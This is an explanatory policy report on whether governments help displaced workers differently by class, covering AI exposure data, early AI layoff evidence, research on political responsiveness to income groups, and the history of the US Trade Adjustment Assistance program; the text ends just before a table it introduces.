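# Whose job losses move policy: trade shocks, automation and AI

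## What is the question, and which workers does it concern?

Displacement means losing a job because an employer imports the product, moves the work abroad or automates it. In the United States, factory workers lost jobs to imports for decades, fastest after about 2000, when Chinese goods began to arrive in large quantities. These workers received little aid. Congress had set up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to pay and retrain them, but the program has taken no new applicants since July 2022. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review of forecasts for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) writes that policymakers failed to effectively shield, retrain or compensate workers displaced by trade or robots.

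Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, affects a different group of workers. It does office work, and the occupations it could affect include lawyers, programmers and financial analysts as well as secretaries and claims clerks. Many of these workers have more schooling and higher pay than the machinists and textile workers who lost jobs to imports, and they are more like the legislators who make policy. Will governments therefore give them help that factory workers did not get?

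### Class, and what governments can do

Social scientists infer class from occupation, education or income, and these measures often place the same worker in different classes. A secretary, a programmer and a surgeon are all white-collar by occupation, because they do office, technical, managerial or professional work, whereas blue-collar workers do manual work in factories, transport and construction. But the programmer and the surgeon normally need a degree, and the secretary usually does not. The secretary's income is closer to a truck driver's than to a programmer's, and many electricians earn more than the secretary. The surgeon, unlike the programmer, also needs an occupational licence, which is legal permission to do the work for pay.

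This report divides white-collar workers into clerical workers and professionals. Clerical workers do routine office jobs, usually without a degree or a licence. Professionals do jobs that normally need a degree, with a licence (doctors, lawyers) or without one (programmers, analysts). The distinction matters because a claim that governments protect "white-collar workers" could be true of surgeons but not of secretaries. Scholars of political influence mostly sort citizens by income, while scholars of voting more often sort them by education or occupation.

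Governments have five possible responses to displacement, which they can combine:

- **Compensation** is money for people who lose work: unemployment benefit, a buyout, or wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when the next job pays less.
- **Retraining** prepares them for other work at public expense.
- **Restriction** limits the cause, through a tariff, a ban on some use of AI or a requirement that a human do the task.
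- **Enablement** speeds the technology up, through investment, infrastructure or lighter rules.
- **Nothing** is also a choice, and a common one.

Under compensation, taxpayers fund help for workers whose jobs have gone. Restriction aims to keep the jobs, and consumers and employers pay for it through higher prices and costs. Tawil describes current US policy on AI as enablement, meaning that the government actively accelerates the technology's progress and spread. Some policymakers see this as a national security necessity in competition with China. In *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, Manning (2025) asked Washington to explore an assistance program for automation modelled partly on TAA.

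### Four rival explanations

Officials may favour people like themselves. Most national legislators hold degrees, many come from law or business, and their friends, donors and children tend to work in similar jobs. If this class explanation is right, officials notice a threat to lawyers and analysts early and treat it as a public problem, but see the same threat to machinists or typists as normal economic change.

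Another account is that workers' influence depends on how organised they are, which means whether they already have a licence, a union contract or a well-funded lobby to use against the new competitor. On this account, dockworkers and doctors could both keep machines from replacing them, while programmers, who have no licence and rarely a union, could not, whatever their degrees. Employers' interests matter too. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, a conversation with Gardels, the MIT economist David Autor observed that import competition hurt American firms along with their workers, whereas many firms will welcome AI as a way to produce with fewer inputs. A furniture maker and its staff could therefore lobby for the same tariff, but an insurer that welcomes AI has no similar reason to side with its claims clerks.

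Voters may also care what caused the job losses. If they demand action against foreign competition but not against machines, imports and offshoring lead to restrictions whatever the class of the workers affected, and automation leads to very little. A programmer whose job moves to Bangalore would get more political attention than one whose employer buys a coding model. AI might not fit this explanation well, because a few well-known companies sell it and voters can blame them by name.

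The last explanation, electoral geography, is that politicians respond to losses concentrated in particular places, especially places where elections are close. Autor described the China shock as very localised, in communities that made furniture, textiles or clothing. AI's effects will be far more spread out. Autor said the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but nobody speaks of a clerical shock because "there is no clerical capital of America".

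For a single worker the four explanations can point in different directions:

| Explanation | Steelworker facing imports | Secretary facing AI | Programmer facing AI | Surgeon facing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Little help | Little help | Early and generous help | Early and generous help |
| Organisation | Help, through the union and the steel firms | Little help | Little help | Protection of the work itself |
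| Blame | Restriction of imports | Little help | Little help, unless the job moves abroad | Little help |
| Electoral geography | Help, if the mills stand in contested states | Little help: the jobs are everywhere | Little help: many of the jobs are in safe states | Little help |

All four explanations predict that secretaries will be neglected, so their neglect would not help us choose among them. Programmers are a much better test, because only the class explanation predicts early help for them. Generous aid or tariffs for steel would count against the class explanation but not against the other three, because steelworkers have unions, face foreign competitors and often live in contested states.

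### How researchers test such claims

Most research on trade and politics compares places. A researcher takes the mix of industries in each county before imports rose and computes

exposure of a county = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × national rise in imports per worker in that industry).

If furniture supplies a fifth of a county's jobs, and furniture imports rise by $10,000 for every American furniture worker, furniture adds $2,000 per worker to the county's exposure. Economists then test whether votes, benefit claims or employment changed more in counties with high exposure than in counties with low exposure, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and it cannot detect a loss that hits every county equally. Research on AI uses the same logic with occupations or workplaces instead of counties.

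Researchers use survey experiments to study motives. They randomly split a sample in half, give each half a different version of the same story, and compare the answers. For example, one half might read that a plant closed because of imports and the other that it closed because of robots. Because the split is random, a clear difference between the halves comes from the version they read.

A conjoint experiment varies many traits at once. Respondents see pairs of invented people who have lost their jobs, with occupation, age, income and cause of job loss drawn at random, and choose whom the government should help first. If they picked welders 55% of the time and accountants 45%, being a welder rather than an accountant would raise the chance of being chosen by ten percentage points, averaged over the other traits. Randomizing the traits separates the effect of occupation from the effects of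 pay and location, which also differ between real welders and accountants. But respondents give up nothing by choosing one profile over another, and a legislature may ignore the public's preference even where the experiment has measured it well.

### Whom AI exposes

Exposure measures how far a technology could affect the tasks of an occupation. A widely used AI score comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2024 rated the listed tasks of each US occupation by whether a language model of GPT-4's generation could halve the time they take. In the version most relevant here, a task counts fully if the model could do this alone and by half if it would need additional software. The score does not forecast job loss, because a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may lose work or may take on more clients. Language models have also improved since then. Tawil reports a test in which expert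 judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as equal to or better than a human's 83% of the time, on professional tasks that took people seven hours on average.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, applied the score to 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. Earlier research had consistently found the highest exposure in well-paid occupations that need education beyond high school, which led to the idea that AI mainly threatens professionals. In their averages for broad groups, however, office and administrative support, with 17.8 million workers, has the highest exposure of any major group, at 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1. Professional and managerial occupations, with 56.9 million workers, average 0.400. They include many people whose work is less exposed to AI, such as nurses.

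Manning and Aguirre then asked which of the exposed could most easily find other jobs. Their index of adaptive capacity has four parts, each an average or median for the occupation:

- savings that a household can spend quickly, after unsecured debts and without counting home, car or business;
- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs, with more weight on large and growing occupations;
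- how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They put the four on a common scale, average them with equal weight and rank the result, so a score of 75 means more capacity than 75% of US workers have.

Exposure and capacity rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. The line between the two groups runs largely between professionals and clerical workers, as a selection of their highly exposed occupations shows:

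| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
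| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56 | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Some occupations don't fit this division neatly. Translators often hold degrees but score low. Accountants and computer programmers have good savings but only middling scores for exposed occupations, because their skills are specialised or their workforce is older.

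About 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a companion article for the Brookings Institution. The groups also differ in pay. Of the index's four parts, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), and workers in the clerical jobs at the bottom have modest savings.

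Where these workers live matters for the electoral explanation. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, Manning and Aguirre found that the share of workers with high exposure and low capacity ranges only from 2.4% to 6.9%, and nine areas in ten lie between 3.1% and 5.2%. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. San Jose, at 2.9%, and Seattle, at 3.1%, are below the average. These figures are consistent with Autor's remark about the missing clerical capital, as no town depends on secretaries the way some once depended on furniture making.

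The ranking's evidence comes mostly from layoffs that hit one firm or one area while the rest of the economy carried on, and Manning and Aguirre warn that the same relationships may not hold if AI reshapes many occupations at once. The weak point is the skill measure, which counts an analyst's skills as an advantage if they suit neighbouring occupations, even though AI often reaches those occupations too. Research on education and job loss also conflicts. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their wages and high school dropouts lost 3%, and a Swedish study by Athey and colleagues in which more educated workers had smaller losses. Savings are a more reliable advantage because they cover living expenses during a long job search, whatever happens to the occupation.

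If the ranking is even roughly right, a government that helped workers according to need would start with secretaries and office clerks, while one that favoured its members' own social class would start with analysts and lawyers.

### How many jobs has AI taken so far?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026 (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Newsweek), up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), so the share attributed to AI rose from under 5% to 21%. The 142,393 cuts equal about one job in a thousand for the roughly 145 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's data.

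An attribution shows only that an employer chose to name AI in public, not that software now does the work. The employer may expect AI to do it later, may be cutting wages to pay for AI equipment, or may prefer to tell investors about modernisation than about weak sales. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, cautions that the count does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. Announced cuts can take years, as when Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It is also hard to tell from the figures which class of worker is losing jobs. Technology companies announced 26% of all cuts in 2026, but those cuts may fall on programmers, recruiters or receptionists.

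Employers can also understate AI's part. Since 2025, New York has asked employers filing the required advance notice of a mass layoff whether AI played a role. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. Either AI is not driving layoffs there or employers are not admitting it. At least some companies appear to give the press a different explanation from the one they give the state, or to use "AI" in a sense too vague for an official form.

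Researchers who work from employment records find much smaller effects on people who already have jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official registers of pay and hours. It compares workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and rules out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Its records end in December 2024, so they do not cover the far more capable systems of 2026. In the United States, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) finds no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in more exposed occupations. American workers expect much worse, and on average told the same researchers that they saw a 20%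 chance of losing their own job to AI within two years.

Young people looking for work are the most likely exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Employers had mostly hired fewer of these young workers rather than dismissed more. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms. But it narrows when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they present the figures as early indicators rather than proof of cause.

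Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found no significant rise among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. That does not contradict the payroll results outright, because recent graduates enter both exposed and sheltered occupations, and a graduate who waits tables counts as employed.

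Evidence on job searches also fits the picture of weak hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find a job, not because more of them lose one. AI explains at most part of the slowdown in hiring. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, traced about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure. The wider labour market was soft but far from collapse in November 2026, when employers shed 6,000 jobs and unemployment stood at 4%, according to Scripps News's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

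On this evidence, AI had caused few layoffs by late 2026 but had probably made it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations, though nobody has established by how much. The form of the loss matters for policy because it affects whether officials can identify the people harmed. When a factory closes, officials know who lost their jobs, where and when, and can send them benefits, but when an insurer leaves forty trainee posts unfilled, nobody knows who would have held them. A graduate who never got a first job has not been displaced in the usual sense, and usually cannot draw US unemployment benefits because eligibility depends on past earnings.

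## Do governments generally listen more to better-off citizens?

If officials favour people like themselves when jobs disappear, they probably favour them on other questions too. Political scientists have looked for this bias by measuring responsiveness, or how much policy changes when the preferences of a group of citizens change. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) concluded that average Americans have little or no independent influence on government policy. Journalists took this as evidence that the United States is an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not say so.

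### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and a research team collected questions from national polls taken between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific policy change. They checked whether the government had made the change within four years. After they dropped changes that the government had made only in part, 1,779 questions remained.

Pollsters use different income brackets in different surveys, so Gilens estimated support for each policy change at the 10th (poor), 50th (middle) and 90th (affluent) percentiles of income. Gilens and Page treat the 50th percentile as the average citizen and the 90th as the economic elite. Someone at the 90th percentile is far more likely to be a doctor or a manager than a billionaire, so this "elite" probably overlaps a good deal with the professionals whose work AI can now do.

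In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had concentrated on policies where support among the affluent and the middle differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, restates the estimate for the affluent, which amounts to

probability of adoption = 1 / (1 + e^(0.86 − 0.47 × L)), where L = ln(share in favour ÷ share against).

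If 20% of affluent Americans favour a change (L = −1.39), it has an 18% chance of adoption. If 80% favour it (L = 1.39), the chance rises to 45%. Gilens found no such relationship for middle-income Americans on these policies.

Gilens and Page went back to all 1,779 questions and ran one regression on the preferances of average citizens, the preferences of the affluent and the positions of organised interest groups. The regression estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Bashir (2015) reprints the results in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. Taken alone, average citizens' preferences had a coefficient of 0.64, a clear link with policy. With the other two factors included, it fell to 0.03, close to zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page inferred that average citizens get the policies they want only when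 richer people or organised groups want them too. The three factors together explained about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so whether a proposal passes depends mostly on other things.

### How often does the middle lose?

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same questions to count how often the majority of affluent people and the majority of middle-income people wanted different things. The two majorities agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or almost 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Bashir found the same split. He also noticed that at least nine of the affluent's wins concern NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, so one decision is counted at least nine times.

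An even score can still hide an advantage. Most proposals fail, so the side that wants no change usually wins, and the middle was more often on that side. Of its 87 wins, 67 were proposals that the affluent wanted and did not get. When the middle wanted a change and the affluent opposed it, the change passed 26% of the time. In the opposite case it passed 37% of the time. Branham and colleagues also brought in the poor:

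| Income groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20% |
| Poor and affluent | 16 | 31% |
| Middle and affluent | 97 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

Compensation, retraining and tariffs all require the government to act, so for displaced workers the success rate of proposals for change matters more than the even split in wins. Proposals that the poor and the middle favoured but the affluent opposed passed about as rarely as proposals that no group favoured, though there were only 54 such disagreements. There is even less evidence on economic policy. By Branham and colleagues' coding, only 35 of the disagreements between the middle and the affluent concerned the budget, the economy, labour or taxes, and the affluent won 20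 of those.

Even when majorities of all three groups wanted a change, 60% of proposals failed. So when the government does nothing for laid-off machinists, the cause may be the general difficulty of changing American policy rather than a bias against machinists.

Enns argues that the middle is well represented even where its level of support for a policy differs from that of the affluent. In one of his invented examples, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% of middle-income people and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both policies, yet both put schools first, so a politician who listened only to the affluent would still start with the middle's first choice. Enns calls this coincidental representation.

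Enns looked at the policies on which support among middle-income and affluent Americans differed by more than ten points, 18% of the total. Even on these, the two groups' support had a correlation of 0.68. He then calculated how likely each policy would have been to pass if the government had ignored the affluent and given the middle the influence that Gilens had estimated for the affluent. About two-thirds of the results fell within the margin of error of the original predictions. When he did the same with strong Democrats and strong Republicans, only about a quarter did, which suggests that Americans' policy preferences differ much more by party than by income.

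Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it is no substitute for influence. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Coincidence is good enough for a laid-off worker as long as affluent citizens also favour helping, but it offers no protection when they don't, for instance because they gain from cheap imports or from the software that replaced the worker.

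### Does the result depend on the method?

It is hard to separate two groups' influence on policy with a regression when the groups nearly always want the same things. Across all the questions, middle-income and affluent preferences correlate at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir simulated data with the corrected correlation and gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4. The method still estimated it as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens disputes this result because the simulation kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated, and those understated average citizens' influence. Without that filter, and without converting outcomes to yes or no, the figure drops below 1%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against Gilens and Page, and the count of wins and losses does not depend on it.

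*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) criticizes Gilens's choice to study only policies on which income groups differ. It argues that this choice introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found in a full dataset vanishes or reverses in parts of it. The influence of middle-income citizens could then seem to disappear because of how Gilens selected the policies. The criticism applies more directly to Gilens's earlier work, since Gilens and Page's main regression used all the questions.

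The bias toward better-off citizens is no weaker in Europe than in the United States, according to *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021), a systematic review of 25 studies with 1,163 estimates. This suggests that American institutions don't cause the bias, since campaign money matters less in Europe and unions are stronger. Researchers who applied Gilens's method to Germany and the Netherlands found very similar results, and in a study of Swiss referendums only the rich appeared to have independent influence. Policy followed the rich and went against the wishes of the poor in about seven in ten comparisons from outside the United States, and in about three in ten American ones.

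Across all countries, the rich appeared better represented than the poor in two-thirds of comparisons, and the poor better represented in 12%. Compared with the middle, the rich appeared better represented in about 60% and worse represented in about 10%. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate a 59% probability of finding that policy follows the rich and goes against the poor when researchers put both groups in the same regression, but only 8% when they analyse each group separately. In separate models, the rich are still better represented than the poor 68% of the time, and better represented than the middle 61% of the time. The direction of the bias is therefore fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on the statistical model, and the most dramatic findings come almost entirely from putting rich and poor in the same regression.

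The length of the period studied also affects the results. The review describes work by Elkjær and Iversen on social spending in 21 rich democracies, in which short-term changes seemed to follow the preferences of the rich but long-run levels followed those of the middle class. This may be because richer people are better informed and adjust their opinions sooner as the economy changes. Policy would then appear to follow them even if the middle class determined the long-run level of spending.

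### Why might officials respond unequally?

The explanation closest to this report's question is that few politicians have ever held a working-class job. In *White-Collar Government* (2013), the political scientist Nicholas Carnes showed that people from such jobs make up more than half of the American workforce but only about 2% of Congress. The few who reach Congress tend to vote further left on economic questions. Elkjær and Klitgaard doubt that legislators' backgrounds explain the whole pattern. The educated middle class is well represented in most European parliaments, yet middle-income Europeans seem to have no more influence than middle-income Americans.

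Officials and voters also learn about the economy from the news. *Whose News?* (Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) compared the tone of economic reporting in American newspapers with the incomes of different groups. The tone closely followed the fortunes of the richest households and hardly moved with everyone else's. The researchers attributed this to reporters covering totals such as economic growth, which in recent decades have risen and fallen with top incomes, rather than to journalists siding with the rich. If so, the national news could stay cheerful while factory towns lost their main employers, and officials would feel less pressure to act. However, the study did not test whether the tone of the news changes policy.

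Gilens found that campaign donations were the explanation most consistent with his results. Rich people give more, and politicians need the money. But if donations drove the pattern, the gap in government responsiveness to rich and poor should be widest on economic policy, on obscure technical measures and in the United States. Elkjær and Klitgaard found no significant difference between policy areas or between specific and general measures, and the gap was wider outside the United States.

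Richer citizens also vote more. *Political Inequality* (2023), a World Inequality Database working paper, argues that the turnout gap has grown because poor people see less and less benefit from voting, whereas most earlier work blamed the time and effort voting takes. Yet turnout cannot easily explain why the rich do better than people on middle incomes, or why policy often appears to ignore the poor altogether. The review also discusses a study of mainly European democracies by Peters and Ensink, which found unequal responsiveness only where turnout was below 40%, but no country in their sample had turnout that low.

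Parties matter too, but less than one might expect. In the American studies, Republicans represented the rich better than the poor in about eight cases out of ten, and Democrats did so in about two out of three. The party in power made almost no difference to the gap between the rich and the middle. These estimates rely largely on old data. Gilens's polls end in 2002, and *Polarization of the Rich*, a study of American voting, finds that affluent voters moved towards the Republicans from the 1950s to the 1990s but are now divided between the two parties. Democrats may therefore have more reason than before to worry about the jobs of well-paid professionals, but polls from the 1980s and 1990s cannot test this.

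### Do officials treat individuals differently?

Surveys and laws leave open whether officials look down on working-class people who approach them. In an audit experiment, researchers test this by sending officials nearly identical requests that differ in one random detail. Carnes and Holbein (2019), in *Do public officials exhibit social class biases when they handle casework?*, ran four:

| Officials | Request | Less affluent sender | More affluent sender | Replies (less / more affluent) |
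|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 North Carolina legislators | Help registering to vote | Dishwasher | Human resources professional | 65.5% / 64.0% |
| The same legislature, six months later | A meeting or phone call | Dishwasher | Human resources professional | 42.4% / 40.0% |
| 719 school principals | Information on music and art | Parent describing money troubles | Parent not mentioning money | 29.1% / 29.6% |
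| 3,433 mayors | Whom to call before digging | Shop clerk, car mechanic or farm worker | Dentist, pharmacist, software developer or financial adviser | 10.3% / 9.4% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. When Carnes and Holbein pooled the experiments, they could rule out an advantage of more than about 1.3 percentage points for the affluent. The method can detect discrimination. In a similar experiment by Butler and Broockman, state legislators answered a man with a typically Black name 5.1 percentage points less often than one with a typically white name.

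An earlier study by Butler did find a class difference. Mayors were more likely to answer a homeowner who asked about advanced school courses than a renter who asked about free school lunches. But because the two asked about different things, the mayors may have been reacting to the question rather than to class. In Carnes and Holbein's study, all the mayors received the same question.

The results make simple snobbery a less plausible explanation of unequal policy, but they don't rule out bias in lawmaking, where help costs money. Answering a dishwasher's email takes a legislator or an assistant a few minutes, whereas a wage insurance programme for dishwashers has to compete with every other claim on the budget.

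### From opinions to lost jobs

Researchers who study government responsiveness group people by income and compare how closely policy follows each group's opinions. The class explanation of displacement instead concerns the occupations of people who lose work and what the government does for them. Income is a poor guide to occupation, especially when pollsters ask about the income of the whole household. Researchers using household income would count a secretary married to a surgeon as affluent, but might not count a programmer supporting a family on one salary.

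Gilens's data bear only on whose opinions count, not on whose losses count, and this is a larger limitation that even a perfect measure of class would not fix. Affluent people can favour generous aid for steelworkers, out of sympathy or because they fear unrest, and a government that listened only to the affluent would then treat steelworkers well. Affluent people can also oppose aid for programmers, perhaps because they own shares in the firms that are replacing those programmers.

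The NAFTA questions, for example, show that the government adopted an agreement that affluent Americans supported more than middle-income Americans did. They do not show what Congress then did for workers whose factories moved to Mexico, or whether it would have done more for professionals, such as accountants, in the same position. To find that out, researchers have to compare what governments gave workers of different classes after similar losses.

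## What did factory workers who lost jobs to trade receive?

The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program offered American factory workers who lost their jobs to imports free training and weekly payments that could last more than two years, while other laid-off workers usually had 26 weeks of unemployment benefit. But few of the workers who lost jobs to imports got anything from TAA, and for years most of those who did waited more than a year.

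### The 1962 bargain

The idea of federal aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports came from a union. David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed it in 1954 while serving on a trade commission appointed by President Eisenhower. The commission rejected the proposal 16 to 1, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history by a former Biden budget official. John F. Kennedy, then a new senator, soon introduced a similar bill. As president, he included the aid in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allowed tariff cuts. George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, told the Senate that the aid was "indispensable to our support of the trade program".

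Together with unemployment benefit, the 1962 benefits could replace up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks while the worker was in training. But workers first had to prove that a tariff cut was the main reason for the rise in imports, and that the imports had cost them their jobs. In the first six years they filed 26 applications with the Tariff Commission, which approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969. Equitable Growth blames the lack of approvals on wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses. By early 1975 the government had certified only about 54,000 workers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a study for Congress.

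### From petition to payment

Congress loosened the test in 1974. Workers no longer had to trace their layoffs to a tariff cut. It was enough that imports had "contributed importantly" to them. The Labor Department took over the decisions, and the procedure then stayed much the same until 2022:

1. Three or more workers, their union or their employer sent the department a petition on behalf of everyone laid off at a plant.
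2. An investigator checked whether the firm had cut a significant number of jobs, whether its sales or output had fallen, and whether imports were an important cause. In the 1980s the department wanted proof that the firm's customers had switched to foreign goods within the past two years.
3. If the department certified the group, the state obtained a list of names from the employer and wrote to the workers.
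4. Each worker then applied to the state for training, a weekly allowance, or help with the cost of moving or of looking for work elsewhere.

In the late 1970s, the first payment typically arrived 14 to 16 months after the layoff. Workers and unions took about seven months to file, often because they had never heard of the program. The department then commonly took five or six months to decide, although the law allowed it 60 days. Another two or three months passed because states failed to tell workers they had qualified. By the time the money came, between 50% and 70% of recipients were back at work. Two-thirds eventually returned to their old jobs, so TAA had mostly paid people for temporary layoffs.

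The department certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, but only 48,000 of them, about 4%, entered training. The government spent $3.9 billion on TAA in those years, of which $43 million went to training, job search and relocation combined. Congress had provided for a trust fund, financed by tariff revenue, to pay for the program, but the White House budget office refused to set it up. In 1980 and 1981, more than 80% of trainees paid their own tuition.

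Carmakers laid off huge numbers of workers in 1980 as imports rose, and about 592,000 of the workers certified that year came from the car industry. Approvals then collapsed, as the Office of Technology Assessment's figures show (rounded here to the nearest thousand workers):

| Fiscal year | Workers applying | Workers certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 215,000 | 140,000 | 65% |
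| 1980 | 841,000 | 685,000 | 81% |
| 1981 | 355,000 | 51,000 | 14% |
| 1982 | 158,000 | 19,000 | 12% |
| 1986 | 168,000 | 93,000 | 55% |

The legal test for eligibility stayed the same throughout these years, but the administration changed. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 wanting to cut spending, and the department began to reject borderline petitions that it would previously have approved. For a time an assistant secretary personally reviewed every petition that covered 50 or more workers. To explain the rejections, the department said that many car-industry petitions came from dealers and parts makers, who did not qualify. However, only about 700 dealership workers had applied in 1981, and the department turned down 78% of applicants from final assembly plants, the same share as from parts plants. In 1982 it certified 65 car workers nationwide. Congress also cut the weekly allowance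 to the level of state unemployment benefit and made it payable only after that benefit had run out.

TAA had partly recovered by the time Chinese imports surged. Congress added a health insurance credit and wage insurance in 2002, and in 2009 it lengthened the allowance and opened the program to service workers. Certifications reached about 280,000 in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980. But the program remained small relative to the job losses. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that Chinese competition cost as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year who had lost jobs to imports from any country, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

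Only about half of eligible workers took up training, the allowance or another major benefit, according to *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012). Some of the rest had probably found jobs already, and others may have missed the deadline to enroll in training. Under the 2002 rules, workers lost the allowance unless they enrolled within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever came later, or obtained a waiver. States issued so many waivers that the deadline rarely made anyone enroll sooner, and the program's staff had to handle the paperwork.

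### The closure of 2022

When Congress renewed TAA in 2015, it set an end date for the program. Eligibility rules narrowed before then, in July 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), workers whose jobs moved abroad now largely qualified only if the work went to a country with a U.S. free trade agreement. A move to Mexico still counted, but a move to China did not. The Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) estimates that about 23,000 production workers lost eligibility this way.

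On July 1, 2022, the department had to stop investigating petitions. The House had passed an extension twice as part of a larger bill, in November 2021 and February 2022, but neither version became law. Workers in groups that the department had already certified kept their right to training and an allowance only if they had been laid off by June 30. Those cut off included 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

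People kept applying after the program ended. By March 3, 2025, the department held 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers and had no power to decide them. Probably far fewer workers would have qualified, because the petitioners supplied the estimates themselves, some layoffs appear twice, and the list includes Wells Fargo and Red Lobster as well as shoe factories and textile mills.

A bill in the House of Representatives, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), would bring TAA back with looser eligibility rules. A single worker could petition, and imports would need only to have contributed to the layoffs, rather than contributed "importantly". The bill would also cover workers whose firms had lost exports, which could help when other countries retaliate against American tariffs. Linda Sánchez of California and 19 other Democrats introduced it on March 4, 2026, and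 the House referred it to the Ways and Means Committee. No revival bill from 2025 or 2026 had reopened the program by September 2026, when the Department of Labor was still telling workers that it could not accept new petitions. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Where the public money went

TAA was not the only public money that reached factory towns. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *China Syndrome*, compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and measured how benefits rose where exposure to Chinese imports rose. To separate China's growing strength as a producer from changes in American demand, they used China's sales to eight other countries to predict its sales to the United States. The table gives the extra annual benefits per resident for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker:

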